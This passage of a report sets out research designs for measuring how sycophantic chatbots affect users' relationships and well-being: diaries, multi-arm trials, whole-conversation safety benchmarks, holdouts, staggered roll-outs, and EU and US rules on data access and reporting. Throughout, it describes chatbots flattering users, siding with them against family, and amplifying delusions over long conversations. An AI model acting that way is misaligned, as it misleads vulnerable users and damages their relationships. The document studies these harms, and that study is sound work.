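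Such results may not last. People who give up chatbots for two weeks know they will soon have them back, so they may just postpone a problem until then. Tappin adds that wide adoption of chatbots changes the alternatives to using one, because the friend someone would have called may be busy with a chatbot too. Researchers would have to repeat the diaries every year or two.

### Trials with several comparison groups

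A year-long trial with sycophantic, neutral and no-AI groups could show whether flattery does harm and whether people would be better off without the chatbot. Suppose average satisfaction with friends ends at 5.5 out of 7 in the sycophantic group, 5.7 in the neutral group and 5.4 in the no-AI group. The developer should then prefer the neutral version, even though the flattered users are better off than people with no chatbot. If the no-AI group scored 5.8 instead, both versions would have done harm. The no-AI group has to answer the same surveys as the other groups, which did not happen in the three-week trial of agreeable advice.

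Keeping people away from chatbots for a year would be difficult. If 30% of the no-AI group kept using them as much as the comparison group, a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations would be measured as 0.14, and the trial would need about 800 people per group instead of 400.

Dose-response trials, such as the steering-vector trial of companion-like AI, can show whether harm rises steadily with the dose or appears only above a certain dose. Researchers could also randomise how much people use a chatbot, for example by capping messages at 10, 30 or 100 a day. This would avoid the main weakness of the OpenAI and MIT trial, in which people chose their own amount of use. But each extra dose leaves fewer participants in each group. With 2,000 people split across five doses, a comparison of two doses can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more.

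### Scoring a conversation from start to finish

Suppose a chatbot tells a man early on that his wife sounds controlling, agrees with his complaints for 20 turns, and finally suggests that he talk to her. An evaluator who reads only the last message will approve. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that most mental health safety tests have this flaw, and that developers should score how a conversation develops turn by turn.

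Psychosis-bench tests chatbots in scenarios of 12 turns. A separate language model scores each reply 0 if it grounds the user in reality, 1 if it perpetuates a delusion and 2 if it amplifies one. It also records whether the chatbot enables harm and when it offers help. SIM-VAIL combines five psychological vulnerabilities with six motives, such as wanting a belief confirmed, to produce 30 scenarios of up to ten turns. Developers have also begun to run longer tests. In a 40-turn OpenAI test on self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation lengthened, while the October version was more stable.

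The same approach could work when a user describes a quarrel with someone. A developer could record how many turns pass before the chatbot first blames the other person, and whether it ever asks for that person's side. In the analysis of Claude's logs, most conversations that risked distorting beliefs grew more extreme as they went on, so it would make sense to measure across turns.

Morrin warns that researchers need to check short tests against longer ones, because harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Published test questions also become less useful once developers train on them. People in very different states of mind can write similar things, so Morrin wants researchers to ask participants after each conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then find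 out how participants sleep that night. Morrin also proposes that patients donate transcripts for researchers to link, with consent, to their health records, which could show hospital admissions but not weakened friendships.

### Asking friends, and asking about the rest of life

Friends and partners can report things that a user misses or won't admit. Researchers could ask each participant to name a friend or partner before anyone knows which chatbot the participant will get. That person would later say how the relationship was going and whether the participant had apologised after their last quarrel. The friend or partner should not be told which chatbot the participant used, because their opinion of AI might affect their answers.

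Broader questionnaires cover parts of life that researchers might otherwise not think to ask about. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, build on a measure with six domains: happiness, health, sense of purpose, character, relationships and finances. They want developers and governments to judge AI partly by whether it improves these domains relative to the alternatives.

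A single overall score could hide harm. If a chatbot improved people's finances by 0.1 standard deviations and worsened their relationships by the same amount, the average would not change. Ruan and colleagues therefore propose rules under which gains in one domain cannot cancel unacceptable losses in another. They have not tested their framework in a trial or calibrated the weights they give each domain. Answers to broad questions also depend on many things besides chatbots, so a narrower question about friendships is a better main outcome for a study of flattery.

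### Using short-run measures to predict long-run effects

A surrogate outcome is a short-run measure that researchers use to predict a long-run one. If it works, they can estimate a one-year effect after a month:

predicted long-run effect = effect on the surrogate × long-run change associated with one unit of the surrogate

For example, suppose a month with a flattering chatbot reduces people's personal talks with friends by 0.3 a week. In an older study, each extra weekly talk was associated with friendships that were 0.1 standard deviations closer a year later. The predicted change in closeness after a year is then −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03 standard deviations.

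This calculation assumes that the chatbot affects friendships only by changing the number of talks. If it also makes people resent their friends, and this reduces closeness by another 0.05, the true effect is −0.08. The calculation also assumes that the older link between talks and closeness is causal and still holds. People with good friends may simply talk to them more. If each extra talk improves closeness by only 0.04, the effect through talks is about −0.01.

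A bad surrogate can even get the direction wrong, as return visits did for the HH version of ChatGPT.

The best way to justify a surrogate measure is to test it. A company could follow the effects of ten past product changes for a year and check whether its one-month measures predicted the effects seen after a year. It would still need to run some long studies, because new features might affect people in ways the earlier ones did not.

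### A year-long holdout, worked through

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who keep an older version of a product after everyone else has moved to the new one. For example, a company with 700 million weekly users that has trained a less sycophantic chatbot could use a holdout to study how the new chatbot affects people's friendships.

The company invites adults who say they ask the chatbot for personal advice at least once a week. Those who agree know they will get one of two versions for a year, but not which. Choosing these users means the study needs far fewer people. If only a fifth of all users sought such advice and flattery affected nobody else, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations among them would average 0.01 across all users. Detecting that smaller average would take 25 times as many people.

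The company trains two variants of each release that differ only in how readily they take the user's side, because freezing the old model would also deprive the holdout group of a year's other improvements. Both groups get every safety fix. Every month the company tests both variants on the same set of quarrels to confirm that the difference remains.

The main outcome is satisfaction with close relationships after 12 months. Participants answer surveys at the start and after 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The surveys also cover where they would turn for advice, how sure they were of being right in their last serious quarrel, whether they made up afterwards, and the six domains of flourishing. A friend or partner rates the relationship at the start and the end.

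The study is designed to detect an effect of 0.05, a quarter of the difference in satisfaction that the three-week trial found. By the usual sample-size formula, this requires 15.7/0.05² = 6,280 people per group at the end. Fewer than a third of the participants in Anthropic's well-being survey answered the follow-up six months later, so the company expects 70% to drop out. It therefore recruits 6,280/0.3, or about 21,000, for each group. Six surveys at $5 each would cost at most $1.26 million for all 42,000 participants. Maintaining two versions of the chatbot might cost more.

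To find out whether dropout has biased the result, the company offers 1,000 randomly chosen dropouts a larger payment to complete the final survey, and checks how they differ from the other participants. People who stop using the chatbot stay in their original group for the analysis, because the version they got may be why they stopped.

Some participants, such as married couples, will affect each other, so the company puts accounts on the same family plan in the same group and asks friends who take part which chatbot they use. Participants may also use a competitor's more flattering chatbot, so the surveys cover that too. Both problems would usually make the two versions look more alike than they are.

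An independent committee reviews the results after 3, 6 and 9 months. If it used the usual 5% threshold at those reviews and again at the end, the risk of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 13%. It therefore stops the study early only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With 6,280 replies per group, that means a difference of about 0.06. If the study stops early for this reason, everyone gets the better version. The committee does not stop the study just because no difference has appeared yet, since a slow effect might appear only in the last months. It reviews any suicide or other crisis immediately, regardless of the average results.

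At the end, the margin of error would be about 0.035 in either direction, so a result near zero would rule out the effect the company was looking for, but not serious harm to a few people. The Centre for Future Generations argues that small average effects in social media research can hide serious harm to particular users. If 5% of users lost 0.6 standard deviations of satisfaction and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.03. The company should also compare how many people in each group lost at least a full point on the 7-point scale. A difference between 10% and 12% would be very unlikely to arise by chance in groups of this size.

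### Staggered roll-outs for effects on groups

A staggered roll-out can help show how a town changes when nearly everyone in it uses the same chatbot, which a holdout can't. A company introduces a new version in randomly chosen communities at different times, and researchers compare the communities that have it with those still waiting. They can survey people who never use the chatbot as well as those who do. To measure effects on public reasoning, they could compare shifts in opinion with those in deliberative polls, as DeliberationBench does, or ask residents to summarise an opposing view and have people who hold it judge whether the summary is fair.

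Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004 to 2006 and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Facebook had not chosen the colleges at random, so the researchers had to allow for existing differences between them. A roll-out designed to be random could avoid that problem.

A trial that randomised whole towns would need many more people than one that randomised individuals, because neighbours resemble each other. If researchers survey *m* people in each town, and a fraction *ρ* of the variation in answers lies between towns, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 200 people per town and *ρ* = 0.02, the factor is about 5. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would then take roughly 31,000 people in 156 towns per group.

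Researchers could learn more by also varying the share of people who get the new version, say 20% in some towns and 80% in others. If people without it change more in the 80% towns, the new version is affecting them through their neighbours. But residents also read national news and talk to people elsewhere, so this design would miss changes that reach the whole country. Once the last towns get the new version, there is also no one left to compare them with.

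### Who could run these studies?

Outside researchers can run diary studies, deactivation experiments and whole-conversation tests without a company's permission. They can also build their own chatbots, as Velez and colleagues did. Only companies can run holdouts and roll-outs on their own products, and they may not welcome evidence that a popular feature harms people.

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) discusses a compromise called "independence by permission", in which researchers state the hypotheses and companies test them. It also cites evidence that the results of industry research often favour the industry. A stronger arrangement would let an outside committee choose which outcomes to measure, control the random assignment and publish the findings whatever they are, though the company would still decide whether to take part.

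### Access to data under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets officially vetted researchers request internal data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(4) allows these requests for research on "systemic risks", which include harm to users' mental well-being and to civic debate. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brought it under the DSA's strictest rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

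These rules may cover only part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but that many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may struggle to get data on conversations without a search, such as those in which users ask for advice about a marriage. Article 40(12) is open to more researchers, but it covers only publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations.

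The vetting process has also been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch had filed one of the first, asking how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay to read the AI Overview. In mid-September regulators still had not approved any requests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes an application filed on the scheme's first day, which Ireland's regulator rejected nearly four months later. The application failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the team was independent of commercial interests.

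Even a successful applicant under Article 40 gets only data that the company already has. If OpenAI has never asked a group of users about their friends, it has no answers to provide. The results of past A/B tests, which researchers have asked platforms to share, could be more useful. They might show which versions a company rejected because people used them less.

### What chatbot laws make companies report

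According to JCOTS, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Most focus on risks such as dependence, self-harm and delusions. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to report annually from July 2027 on how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to users' suicidal thoughts.

JCOTS suggests similar duties for Virginia, where lawmakers have not yet passed a chatbot law. Its options include reports on crisis referrals and inappropriate responses to crises, and an annual summary of users' complaints. It also proposes collecting figures from local mental health services and reviewing after a year whether all this information has been useful.

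These reports could help regulators find acute harms but are unlikely to reveal slow ones. A user who is pleased to hear that her sister was to blame will not complain, and the sister may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A law aimed at slow harms could instead require the largest companies to keep a holdout group after major changes in a chatbot's behaviour and publish the survey results.

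### The missing baseline in the EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to make people take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover, even if they did not intend the harm. Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise". By mid-2026 he knew of no major enforcement case that might have settled this.

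The choice of baseline could determine whether a chatbot appears to have caused harm. Suppose a man stops speaking to his brother after a flattering chatbot takes his side. With no chatbot, he might have brooded and stopped speaking to him anyway. A loyal friend might have encouraged him to do so, while a neutral version of the chatbot might have persuaded him to ring his brother. Only the comparison with the neutral version suggests that the chatbot changed his decision.

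A neutral version of the same chatbot seems the fairest baseline for judging a developer, because the developer controls only the chatbot. A holdout can also test this comparison. But a regulator would still have to show that flattery is a manipulative technique and that the harm was significant, which is difficult when the effect on each person is small.

Evidence about groups also can't show which individuals were harmed. If 3% of people with the flattering version broke with a relative during the year, compared with 2% of those with the neutral one, at least a third of the breaks in the flattered group would not have happened with the neutral version, but nobody could tell which ones.
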